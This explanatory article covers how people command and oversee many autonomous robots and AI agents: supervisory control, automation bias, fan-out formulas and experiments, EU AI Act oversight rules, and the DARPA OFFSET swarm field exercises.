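# Human command and oversight of many autonomous robots and assistants

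## What commanding many machines requires

In human command of autonomous machines, a person sets goals for robots, vehicles or software that then act largely on their own, and keeps some means of correcting or stopping them. The people who direct or watch these machines are called operators. Many operators are now in charge of several machines at once, such as warehouse robots, driverless taxis, drones, or AI agents, which use tools to carry out a task over many steps without a prompt for each one. Policymakers and companies commonly treat the operator's presence as the safeguard. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer does not make the oversight reliable.

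One operator might be in charge of forty delivery robots in a city, each of which works without trouble for most of the day. Checking them in turn, without breaks, would give each robot ninety seconds of attention an hour and leave it unwatched the rest of the time. The operator can redirect or stop any robot. But commanding the robots, rather than only answering for them when something goes wrong, requires several things besides these controls.

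### Supervisory control

The operator's job, which engineers call supervisory control, is to give goals to machines that act on their own, watch them, and step in when needed. William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan, two engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), set out the idea in IEEE Spectrum (1967). Their main concern was distance. A signal takes about 2.6 seconds to reach a mechanical arm on the Moon and return, and at least 188 seconds for one on Mars. People working with such a delay tend to make a short move, wait to see the result, and move again, so the time a job takes grows roughly in proportion to the delay. A job of fifty moves would involve a little over two minutes of waiting if the arm were on the Moon and more than two and a half hours if it were on Mars. Ferrell and Sheridan proposed putting a computer next to the arm to control the fine movements using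 its own sensors. The person on Earth would set a sequence of subgoals from time to time, adjust the machine's settings, and make up for its limited ability to decide.

A person who only occasionally needs to instruct one machine has time to instruct others. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the record of a workshop at the US National Research Council, noted that one supervisor with one computer may serve many lower-level control systems. The term "supervisory control" comes from management, where a supervisor gives staff general directions and the staff work out the details and report back in summary. Sheridan and Hennessy described the human's role as a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring what it does, intervening when necessary, and learning from the result.

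The supervisor cannot be aware of everything that happens in the system, because it is complex and the machines act partly on their own. An operator who knew everything about each of forty robots would have no use for their autonomy. The supervisor also sees and acts only through the computer, and so may not know whether a machine is responding to new information from its surroundings or just executing a fixed translation of the last order.

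The cycle contains two jobs that are easily confused. Command means setting goals, through planning and instructing. Oversight means noticing and correcting errors, through monitoring and intervening. A dispatcher who sends out forty robots in the morning and never checks on them is only commanding, while a safety watcher who can halt a robot but can't tell it where to go is only overseeing. Instructing forty robots can be about as easy as instructing one, but robots mostly get into trouble separately, so more robots need more oversight. A person can therefore command more robots while overseeing each one less, and the dispatcher's screen may not show this.

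### Approving, watching and reviewing

Oversight comes in three modes, named for the person's position relative to the machine's loop of sensing and acting. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual scheme, in which a human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop monitors and intervenes in exceptional cases, and a human over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance afterward.

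Approval is probably the strictest of these when one machine makes a few weighty decisions, but it may not be when there are forty machines. If each of forty robots asks for permission once every ten minutes, the operator faces 240 requests an hour, which leaves fifteen seconds for each and no time for anything else. Mitchell and colleagues describe how people who get many such requests from AI agents tend to develop "approval fatigue", in which they keep clicking yes and stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

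Designers therefore move the person onto the loop. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) equates this position with supervisory control and recommends it for scaling better while keeping people accountable. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines the role of a human on the loop as purely corrective, because the process reaches a decision by default and the person can only veto, modify or confirm it. If the operator is looking elsewhere, a robot that needs approval waits at the kerb, while one that is only being watched crosses the road, and the consequences may be much more serious than a delay. The definition requires only that an effective intervention be possible, but most of the evidence on operators concerns how likely they are to intervene in time.

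Review after the fact can reveal patterns that no single trip would show, such as a whole fleet passing slightly too close to pedestrians. It cannot undo an injury, so it suits errors that people can easily reverse. An operator with forty robots would sensibly use all three modes, keeping approval for rare and irreversible actions. This requires someone to be able to identify those actions in advance.

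### Four conditions

For the operator to be in command of the forty robots, four things have to hold.

The operator needs enough attention to notice trouble on one machine while the rest keep running. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argued that AI agents shift the central problem of oversight from issuing commands to allocating attention. Researchers try to measure the limit through experiments on fan-out, the number of robots one operator can keep working at once.

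The operator also has to be able to judge the machines' work. An operator can see at a glance that a delivery robot is stuck against a bollard. Checking a long computer program or a difficult proof takes more than a glance, and even unlimited attention may not be enough. Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check.

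When the operator corrects a machine, the correction has to take effect. A dead radio link or a faulty stop button can prevent that. A sufficiently capable machine could also, in principle, work around the correction. This is why researchers care about corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it.

Finally, the operator must hold command legitimately, meaning that a law, an employer or a chain of command gave them the role and can hold them to account. A thief with a stolen password could be attentive, expert and promptly obeyed without having any right to command. Honest organisations can have a milder problem when it is unclear who may give which orders. *Teams*, a review of research on groups of people and robots, raises the questions of who has authority to instruct a robot, at what level (strategic, tactical or operational),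 and how to resolve conflicting orders when a robot answers to several people.

The closest published parallel is in philosophy and law. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) took the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argued that oversight works when the overseer has causal power over the system, knows enough about the situation, has self-control, and has fitting intentions. Causal power corresponds to being obeyed, and knowledge to being able to judge. Attention falls under self-control, and their example is a fleet of autonomous vehicles so dull to oversee that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders.

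Their list has no real counterpart to legitimacy. It includes fitting intentions, but this means wanting to avert the risk, which a well-meaning intruder does and a lawful commander may not. Leaving out legitimacy makes sense if reducing risk is the only goal. The omission matters more when the machines are armed, or when there are so many that whoever commands them holds real power.

Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible, and that an effective overseer must be morally responsible. On this view, an operator who had no realistic chance of noticing a failing robot is not morally responsible for what it did, even if the employer's job description assigns that responsibility to the operator.

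### Automation bias

Even an operator with time to look may not look critically. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews earlier research and describes two kinds of error that this bias produces. People commit errors of commission when they follow bad advice, as when the operator approves a route through a flooded underpass because the planner suggested it. They commit errors of omission when they miss a problem that the system did not flag. Omission is probably the greater danger with forty machines, since the operator depends on flags to decide where to look.

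In 1999, Skitka and colleagues reported that flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when the automation was there, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct the wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. The effort result matters for someone commanding forty machines, because every check takes effort away from something else.

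People do not always defer, though. Sterz and colleagues call the findings mixed, because operators have caught errors in automated systems in real cases, but in other studies people overrode correct outputs. Sheridan and Hennessy pointed out that operators act on how trustworthy a system seems, which may differ from how trustworthy it is, and that an operator who trusts too little spends a lot of extra time checking low-level functions. Past some point, doing the job by hand is quicker. The aim is trust that matches the machine's reliability, which an operator can learn only from feedback on how often the machine was right.

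Asking people to decide before they see the system's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool*. But this takes up the time automation was meant to save, so an operator with forty robots could do it for only a handful of decisions a day. Explanations are less dependable, because they can increase over-reliance, though they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone.

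### What automation leaves to people

As the machines get better, operators can also lose the skills they need to take over from them. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) wrote that designers of process plants and aircraft automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, including taking over when conditions turn abnormal. The operator therefore gets the hard cases without the routine work that used to maintain the necessary skills. Bainbridge argued that someone who once ran the plant by hand but has since only watched it may now be an inexperienced operator at the moment when the plant needs a better one than average.

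Bainbridge drew on laboratory studies of vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Monitoring therefore requires an alarm, and someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. Bainbridge called the monitor's task impossible where the owners had installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

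A 1960s experiment at MIT gave early signs of part of this. Ferrell and Sheridan described how their colleague S. G. McCandlish simulated a remote gripper that moved a block from one hole to another, and gave practised operators automatic routines for parts of the task, such as centring the block. The routines eventually reduced the number of commands operators used. But operators performed worse on the part of the task that had no routine, and seemed to use the routines to make the job easier rather than to score better. When a routine had bugs, they kept calling up the display to reassure themselves that it still worked.

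It is not obvious how much of Bainbridge's argument applies to forty robots. Bainbridge acknowledged that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice. If each of the forty robots needs help once in forty hours of work, the operator gets about one call an hour, which may be enough to stay in practice. But each call comes from a robot the operator was not watching. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would arrive a quarter of an hour to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. A fleet operator can't take that long when a robot is blocking a tram line. As the robots improve, the calls also become rarer and more unusual, and the owner will be tempted to assign more robots to each operator.

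Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. A delivery robot can usually stop safely at the kerb, but an aircraft in flight can't. Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, since a controller that compensates for a fault can hide it until nobody can recover. To maintain operators' skills, Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. The systems that fail least often may need the largest investment in training, and a company that buys automation to save labour is unlikely to want to pay for it.

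Bainbridge based the argument in *Ironies of Automation* on plant experience and older studies, and did not test it as a whole. Mitchell and colleagues extend it to AI agents, arguing that long use of agents wears down the skills needed to oversee them. They wrote a position paper, and the evidence specific to agents is still early, much of it users' own reports. But the mechanism is the one Bainbridge described. Agents also produce plans, messages and results faster than anyone can read them, which was less of a problem for plant operators.

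### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law already reflects some of these findings. The current text of *Article 14*, on the European Commission's website, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override the system, and stop it in a safe state. For remote biometric identification, with some exceptions for policing and border control, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

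These rules do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The law firm Cooley (2026) attributes the extended deadlines to the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026.

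Mitchell and colleagues complain that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether a person could realistically do it at each decision. The same complaint could be made about Article 14, which requires oversight measures proportionate to a system's risks, autonomy and context of use but sets no limit on how many systems one person may oversee at a time.

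## How many robots one person can run: the fan-out experiments

Fan-out depends mainly on neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably without its operator's attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to get it working acceptably again. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) combined the two in a formula that researchers still use to choose fleet sizes.

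### The formula

If an operator gives a robot an order and then ignores the robot, it usually does well at first and worse as time passes, because it meets an obstacle or drifts off course. Olsen and Goodrich had the designer pick the lowest acceptable level of performance for the task. The neglect time (NT) is how long the robot stays above that level. They preferred the term interaction effort (IE) for the operator's side, since most of the effort is mental and nobody can time it directly. In the simple case, IE is the number of seconds the operator spends on the robot.

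A full cycle of attention and neglect lasts IE + NT. The share of the operator's time that one robot takes up is its attention demand:

attention demand = IE / (IE + NT)

If a robot takes up a tenth of the operator's time, the operator has time for ten of them, so fan-out is the inverse of attention demand:

fan-out = (IE + NT) / IE

Suppose each robot needs 10 seconds of interaction and then runs alone for 90. Its attention demand is 10/100, or 0.1, and the fan-out is 10. The operator spends 10 seconds on each robot in turn and gets back to the first just as its 90 seconds run out. For one operator to run 40 delivery robots at 10 seconds each, every robot would have to run alone for 390 seconds. An ordinary car has almost no neglect time, so its attention demand is close to 1 and a person can drive only one.

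Making robots more autonomous can lower fan-out. More autonomy usually lengthens neglect time, but it can also lengthen the interaction. Olsen and Goodrich imagined a robot that takes its orders as statements in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, yet writing the orders could take so much effort that the operator would be worse off. If neglect time doubled to 180 seconds but each instruction took 30 seconds, fan-out would fall from 10 to 7.

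Fan-out can also rise without any benefit. A slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so its neglect time is longer. Halving the speed of the robots in the example would raise neglect time to 180 seconds and fan-out to 19, but 19 robots at half speed would cover slightly less ground than 10 at full speed.

Interaction effort isn't a constant either. Olsen and Goodrich divided it into choosing which robot to help, getting to know its situation, planning what it should do, and expressing the plan as commands. Choosing takes longer when there are more robots. Software can rank the robots by need, but a bad ranking may be worse than visiting them in rotation. For example, a ranking based on lack of progress would keep a robot with a broken wheel at the top, even though the operator should probably abandon it. Olsen and Goodrich thought getting to know each new situation was probably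 the biggest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots became.

### Races through simulated mazes

Olsen and Wood tested the idea with simulated robots in *Fan-out* (2004). They first tried to measure neglect time by leaving a robot alone until it got stuck, but this gave figures that were much too high. Videotapes showed that people stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and gave it short, easy goals when they didn't trust it. So Olsen and Wood switched to activity time, which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Fan-out then equals activity time divided by interaction time. This matches the neglect-time formula if the robot keeps moving while the operator deals with it. If it instead stands still during a ten-second interaction and then works for 90 seconds, its activity time is 90 seconds and the fan-out is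 9.

Participants had to find ten targets in a maze that stayed hidden until a robot had explored it. Each person had eighteen robots, more than anyone was likely to manage, and Olsen and Wood measured fan-out as the average number of robots in motion. Some early participants collected their pay without trying very hard, so the later sessions were races between eight people for cash prizes. The simple robots stopped at the first obstacle. The bouncing robots rebounded from obstacles as long as they could still get closer to the goal, and the planning robots could see a short distance around them and work out a path.

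| Robot | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bouncing | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Planning | 5.11 | 9.09 |

Clearing some of the obstacles nearly doubled fan-out for the planning robots, so fan-out depends on the surroundings as well as on the robot. A fleet operator who measured fan-out in a quiet suburb could not safely use the same number in a city centre.

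Olsen and Wood checked the formula using the fact that all the robots had the same controls, so each interaction should take the operator about the same effort. They computed this effort by dividing activity time by fan-out and got 3.06, 2.77 and 2.88 for the simple, bouncing and planning robots in the denser maze, with no statistically significant difference. This checks only consistency, because they never measured interaction time independently. The check partly failed in later races, when a smaller display forced people to scroll and the computed effort rose by 46% for the simple robots but by about 25% for the others.

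In another race, fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62 as the bouncing robots became faster, and the computed effort per interaction fell from 3.51 to 2.53. Olsen and Wood suggested that people put less effort into monitoring and switching when fewer robots are running. If so, anyone who times an operator with one or two robots and then applies the formula will overestimate fan-out for a large team. The simulated robots never crashed or broke down, and Olsen and Wood acknowledged that people would therefore trust them more than real robots.

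### Robots that wait for help

The basic formula assumes that the operator turns to each robot the moment its neglect time runs out. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped this assumption. A robot may have to wait in a queue because the operator is busy with another one, or it may wait because the operator has not noticed that it needs anything. Adding both kinds of waiting time (WT) to the interaction time (IT) gives:

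fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

With no waiting, this is the same as the original formula. If each robot in the example spends 5 seconds in the queue per cycle, the fan-out drops from 10 to 7. If it also spends 15 seconds in trouble before the operator notices, the fan-out falls to 4.

Cummings and Mitchell had twelve people, most of them with military or piloting experience, each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds in the queue for the operator's attention, and an average of 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed a problem. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. Including the waits reduced the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The 36% drop came with the most automated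 version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within thirty seconds.

More help from the software did not always reduce waiting. In one version, the computer pointed out busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes, and people became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so this comparison is weak evidence. At both levels of difficulty, people mostly failed to notice problems rather than being too busy to deal with them, which is the more important finding for oversight.

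The revised formula also has a weakness, because it counts a robot's waiting time as operator time. This is reasonable when the robot waits because the operator has lost track, but less so when it waits in a queue, since the operator is then working on another robot whose interaction time the formula already counts.

An earlier experiment suggests that the resulting estimate can be far too low. In *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (2007), Crandall and Cummings had twelve people run teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots. Participants had eight minutes to collect objects from a maze, and lost a point for each robot still inside at the end. To pick up an object, they had to find a city on a map of the United States, which stood in for studying a robot's video. Teams of between four and six robots scored best. The revised formula, applied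 to the measured times, gives an estimate of less than two robots. The basic formula gave anything from about 2.5 to 4.3, depending on which team size the times came from.

Measured neglect time rose from 22 seconds in teams of two robots to 52 seconds in teams of eight, even though the robots were identical. People with only two robots came back to each one sooner, so a measure meant to describe the robot partly reflected the operator's habits.

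Irregular timing can raise the useful team size above the formula's figure. Mau (2007), in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, concluded from mathematics and simulation that when interaction and neglect times vary, the largest useful team is always at least as big as the formula predicts. If ten robots need help at uneven intervals, the operator will sometimes have nothing to do, and an eleventh robot can use that time. Uneven intervals also create queues, so Mau's result suits work such as surveying a field, where a robot can wait with little harm, better than work such as driving in traffic, where several requests at once can be dangerous.

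### Two operators and spare capacity

An operator who runs as many robots as the formula allows is always busy. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the ten-second example, 70% corresponds to seven robots.

Sharing the robots between operators is one way to leave them some spare attention. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* (2010), Whetten, Goodrich and Guo had 48 people search simulated buildings for bombs, 16 alone and 32 in pairs. Half the sessions also involved clearing mines outdoors, which raised the number of robots from six to fourteen. During the sessions, a "commander" kept asking questions in a chat window so the researchers could see how much attention people had left over.

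People in pairs each managed over 35% fewer robots than people working alone. In the sessions with only bombs, each person in a pair averaged 2.19 robots, compared with 3.47 for someone working alone. In the sessions with mines, people in pairs each answered 42% more of the commander's questions than people working alone, and reported 36% less mental activity and 27% less time pressure. Three quarters of the people working alone in those sessions felt at least somewhat unsuccessful, while nearly 69% of those in pairs rated their success as satisfactory or better.

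The second person added less to the search itself. Pairs found an average of about 30 mines between them, compared with 28 for people working alone. Whetten and colleagues attribute the small difference to the task. Most mines lay around the entrances to buildings, and once someone had cleared those, the rest were harder to find and mattered less. In the bombs-only sessions there were just five buildings to search, so extra robots could not speed up the search much. Judging the second operator only by the number of mines found would miss the gain in spare attention.

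Pairs that divided the work did better at clearing mines. The more unevenly the partners split the mine-clearing robots, the more mines they found (a correlation of 0.89), but there was no such relationship for bombs.

Whetten and colleagues then simulated operators whose robots needed attention a tenth of the time, as in the ten-second example. The simulated team performed best when the operator worked at about half capacity, because the operator could use the free time to attend to robots before they got into difficulty. Two operators with five robots each outperformed one operator with ten, even after losing 20% of their performance to coordination. The one-half figure depends on the simulation's assumptions, including that robots improve steadily with attention and decline steadily without it. The general point that an operator with spare time can prevent some problems seems more reliable.

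Real drone operators also benefit from teamwork, but not always. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, found that an experienced operator could supervise the condition of up to fifteen simulated drones but direct the missions and cameras of only three. Beyond that limit, teams generally did better than one person with the same number of drones, except when the tasks were similar or the drones' areas overlapped. In those cases, one person had the advantage of not having to coordinate with anyone.

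### When the operator misjudges the robot

The difficulty with neglect time in Crandall and Cummings's experiment led to a new model in *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), which splits neglect time into how long the robot can run by itself and how long the operator thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the gap between the operator's estimate and the robot's ability widens.

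Suppose, roughly, that each robot can run alone for 90 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of the operator's attention. An operator who judges this correctly has time for ten robots. One who trusts them for only 40 seconds returns to each robot every 50 seconds and has time for only five. If an operator with ten robots instead expects each to run for 150 seconds, every robot stands idle for a minute per cycle, and on average only about six are working. Training the operator to judge the robots better could help in both cases, without any change to the robots.

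In a study by Perkins and colleagues, the new model predicted fan-out more accurately than the two most common older models, both of which overestimated it. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) confirmed the improvement in a second test setting. After correction for measurement error, the new model's estimates were bounded, while the older models' estimates were not. The older models' overestimates seem to conflict with Crandall and Cummings's results, in which the older formulas mostly gave values that were too low. Part of the conflict may come from how the true fan-out was defined, because Crandall and Cummings took it to be the best-scoring team size.

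*A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, a doctoral dissertation (Perkins, 2025), extended the model to operators who command whole groups at once. Across three experiments, the number of robots a person could run depended on how well the operator's attention matched the robots' ability, not only on the robots' autonomy. Group commands allowed larger teams but measurably reduced how well the operator could see and direct any individual robot.

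### Busy robots and unnoticed errors

The main objection to fan-out as a guide to safe team size is that a robot may be busy doing the wrong thing. Olsen and Goodrich themselves described a robot that quickly approaches its target while driving into a dead end. By a measure based on current progress, that robot needs no attention. An operator could therefore achieve a high fan-out while leaving many errors uncorrected. Similarly, Crandall and Cummings found that teams of six and eight robots collected more objects than smaller teams but also left more robots behind in the maze.

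More recently, *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used the formula to plan an experiment on drones that inspect buildings. Each drone needed about 25 seconds of help every 263 seconds, which gives a fan-out of 10.6. Six experienced pilots then supervised five, ten and fifteen simulated drones through a mixed-reality headset. Three times in each seven-minute session, the researchers froze the simulation, hid the display, and asked questions such as how many drones had stopped and why.

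Each drone did almost as much work in a fleet of ten as in a fleet of five, covering an average of 38.2 inspection points compared with 39.6. The formula's estimate of about ten looks right judged by output, but the pilots' scores on questions about the drones' status fell from 0.86 to 0.63, where 1 is perfect. With fifteen drones, output fell to 32.1 points per drone and the score to 0.61. Output may have fallen partly because there was too little work left, since the fifteen drones covered about 480 of the 532 points available. Six pilots are too few for precise estimates, and their scores varied widely. Still, most of the professionals thought five drones was a realistic number for actual flights, half the formula's estimate.

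Hancock, Mouloua and colleagues (2007), in *Provocation*, doubted that the ratio of drones to operators was the right question. They preferred one drone per operator, and expected the pressure for higher ratios to leave operators overloaded and confused. Porat and colleagues quote a reply by John Senders, who argued that one person could handle several machines given suitable controls and displays. He also thought the ratio became irrelevant if one treated all the operators as a single flexible team.

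Porat and colleagues' own work gives Senders some support on displays. Five experienced military operators began by checking five drones against a paper checklist, which took five minutes per drone, and they caught most faults late. After the researchers added indicators for values outside the normal range and put all the drones on one screen, operators detected faults in an average of five seconds. Doubling the drones to ten made no difference. However, the new display did not help operators find the cause of a fault, which had taken an average of 13 minutes. Such indicators also catch only the faults that someone has thought to define, so operators can still make errors of omission.

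Defenders of the formula can also reply that critics expect too much of it. Olsen and Wood mainly wanted to compare interfaces, and Cummings and Mitchell said that their version sets an upper limit and does not predict how many vehicles a person can control. Good performance also doesn't have to mean movement, since Olsen and Goodrich left the choice of measure open and listed mistakes and damage among the options. If the risk of a collision becomes unacceptable after a delivery robot has gone thirty seconds unwatched, its neglect time is thirty seconds, even if it could keep driving for ninety. With ten seconds of interaction, the fan-out is 4.

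This answers the objection in principle, but researchers can find that thirty-second point only if they see enough errors to know how the risk grows. Sessions in the experiments by Xu, Crandall and Cummings and their colleagues lasted seven to thirty minutes. A robot that drives into someone once in ten thousand hours would almost certainly complete all of those sessions without an accident.

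## One commander and a hundred robots: the DARPA field exercises

In most of the fan-out experiments, people directed robots one at a time, so every extra robot took up more of their attention. The commander of a swarm, a large group of robots that coordinate among themselves, can give one order to many robots at once. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, tried this outdoors in its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics programme (OFFSET), which ran six field exercises in mock towns on military training grounds. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the last exercise, held at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, in November 2021, and concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

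### The mission and the robots

Two teams took part, and Adams and colleagues belonged to the one led by the company Raytheon BBN. The robots had to gather clues around the town, use them to find a "high-value target", and secure it. Printed tags on walls, boxes and the ground stood in for civilians, enemies, explosives and clues. Some tags had Bluetooth devices that could disable a robot that came too close. A disabled robot could not continue the mission until a "medic" revived it.

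The robots were small commercial models. The rovers cost about $3,600 each and the drones between $750 and $3,900. A drone's battery lasted 10 to 20 minutes. The team also used simulated robots, which received the same commands and appeared on the same display as the real ones.

In the sessions that Adams and colleagues list, no commander had a hundred real robots moving at once. On 16 November, when DARPA had invited visitors, the team set out 91 real robots, and the commander deployed 74 of them in the first 35 minutes, many of them more than once. The team then added 30 simulated robots, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, at least 12 of which must have been simulated. Fewer robots were active at any one moment than these totals suggest, because drones kept returning for new batteries and hostile tags disabled many robots soon after launch. The next day, more than a hundred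 robots had orders at the same time, but all of them were simulated. In the final session, two commanders shared the 140 real robots that were available.

The other team came closer. *Command and Control of a Large Scale Swarm Using Natural Human Interfaces* (Williamson, Taranta and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which one operator launched up to a hundred vehicles at once. The team judged the test a success but published no measurements of how well the operator kept up.

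### From one order to many robots

The commander in Adams's team wore a virtual-reality headset and stood in a cold concrete-block room. The commander could hear the drones take off but could not see any of the robots directly. Walker, Hamell and colleagues (2023) describe the display in *Immersive Interaction Interface (I3)* as a sand table, like the model landscapes that officers use to plan operations. It showed a miniature of the town that the commander could turn, enlarge and move around in. Robots on the same task appeared as a group in one colour. The commander could point at a single robot to see its battery level, radio link, equipment and current task.

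To inspect the outside of a building, the commander pointed at it and chose a "tactic", or ready-made behaviour, called Surveil, without having to name any robots. A program called the dispatcher then selected suitable nearby drones with the right cameras (forward-facing for the walls and downward-facing for the roof). Each drone planned its own route, flew above the rooftops and descended to read the tags. If a drone's battery ran low, another could take over. A marker on the sand table tracked the tactic until it was complete, and a synthetic voice announced any failure. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compared the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes minor adjustments to it.

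The team prepared many of the tactics in advance and tested them in simulation. It combined the tactics into a mission plan with several phases, which appeared above the sand table as a branching tree. Parts of the plan did not start until the commander pressed a virtual red button. Typically the robots surveyed the town in the first phase, used the clues to locate the target in the second, and secured it in the third. The survey had a separate button for each district, which reduced the risk of drones colliding on their way to and from the launch area.

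On 16 November the team planned to launch all 91 robots with just eight tactics. Ordering them out individually, at ten seconds each, would have taken about fifteen minutes. A drone's battery lasts roughly that long, so the first drones would have been returning as the last ones left. The same eight tactics could have launched 200 robots.

Walker and colleagues describe this the way computer scientists describe a program's running time. If an operator controls *n* independent robots, the effort grows in proportion to *n*. If the operator also has to manage how the robots interact, it probably grows with *n*², since ten robots form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. In an ideal swarm, the robots handle the interactions themselves, and the operator's effort grows more slowly than *n* or stays constant. The fan-out formula then no longer applies, because the operator treats the whole swarm as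 one unit. Leaving the swarm alone may even help, because some swarms need time to settle after an order and start again if a new one comes too soon.

The commander has few decisions to make only when the dispatcher can be left to choose the robots. In one session the dispatcher was mixing real and simulated drones in the same tactics, and a teammate told the commander to launch only simulated ones. A mistake could have endangered people working in the launch area, so the commander had to pick drones one by one. One commander said that without automatic selection they were "stuck in the mud" and could not attend to anything higher-level. Commanders could also have to direct individual robots to place a rover within range of a tag or free a robot that others were blocking.

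Such exceptions still increase with the size of the swarm. If one robot in twenty needs individual help, the operator has five to help in a swarm of 100 and ten in a swarm of 200. Walker and colleagues repeatedly saw single failures distract and stress the operator enough to affect the mission, even though in theory a swarm keeps working when some of its members fail. They concluded that an OFFSET commander deals with a swarm early in a mission and more often with individual robots towards the end, when the fan-out limits apply again.

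### Measuring the commander's workload

Adams and colleagues wanted to know how often the commander's workload, meaning the task's demands on attention, senses and body, became too high. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter recorded noise. Neural networks used these signals to estimate mental, physical, speech and hearing workload separately, and the researchers combined the estimates into an overall score every five seconds. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and a score of 25 or less meant the commander had too little to do. About every ten minutes, an experimenter also asked the commander to rate each kind of workload, along with stress and fatigue, from 1 to 7.

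Over twelve sessions, 377 of the 12,181 usable scores (3.1%) counted as overload, or about 31 minutes out of 17 hours. Adams and colleagues report 3.2%, apparently because they divided by the number of normal scores instead of the total.

They also write that workload frequently crossed the overload threshold, and the two statements are compatible. Overload occurred in eight of the twelve sessions, often in short bursts when the commander was especially busy. In the first 35 minutes of the visitors' day, 16% of the scores were in overload, including an unbroken spell of more than two minutes. The average across all sessions is much lower because it includes quieter periods, such as when the commander was waiting for the team to restart the network. Adams told Oregon State University that overload lasted "just for a few minutes at a time", though that can be a long time when drones are in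 the air.

The number of robots does not explain when overload happened. The highest share of overload scores in any session, 9.5%, came on a rainy day when the team worked in a hotel conference room and the commander had only 26 simulated robots. The final session, with the largest swarm, had no overload scores, although only one of the two commanders wore sensors. The longest spell of overload lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds, on 17 November, when network failures had kept almost all the real robots on the ground and the commander was trying to give orders through a system that kept failing.

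These scores show when workload rose and fell more reliably than they show exactly how long the commanders were overloaded. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers used a fixed value for visual workload, the average from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. A fixed value cannot show moments of visual overload, and watching the display was probably a large part of the job. In the five sessions where the noise meter recorded valid data, it worked only about a fifth of the time, and the researchers replaced missing readings with random values from a similar range. Some speech data was also missing.

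Other errors probably raised the scores. On the visitors' day the physical score was in the overload range although the commander was hardly exerting themselves, most likely because stress had raised their heart rate. The commanders' own ratings were generally lower than the computed scores, but the ratings were incomplete. On 17 November the experimenter was distracted and missed the rating due at 12:40, when the computed score was high.

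### Failures in the field

Adams and colleagues report that the commanders successfully completed the missions. But they don't say how many objectives the commanders met, and some of the individual sessions they describe went badly.

On 17 November the wind gusted to 28 miles per hour, and network problems took up most of the first hour and a half. The commander launched the plan at 13:31, but the display was not receiving data from the robots. Almost immediately, drones of the oldest model began to fall, probably because the wind had tilted them beyond their limits. Teammates asked the commander to recall the others, but the commander could not give any orders until the data came back, and began the recall only at 13:37, about six minutes after the launch.

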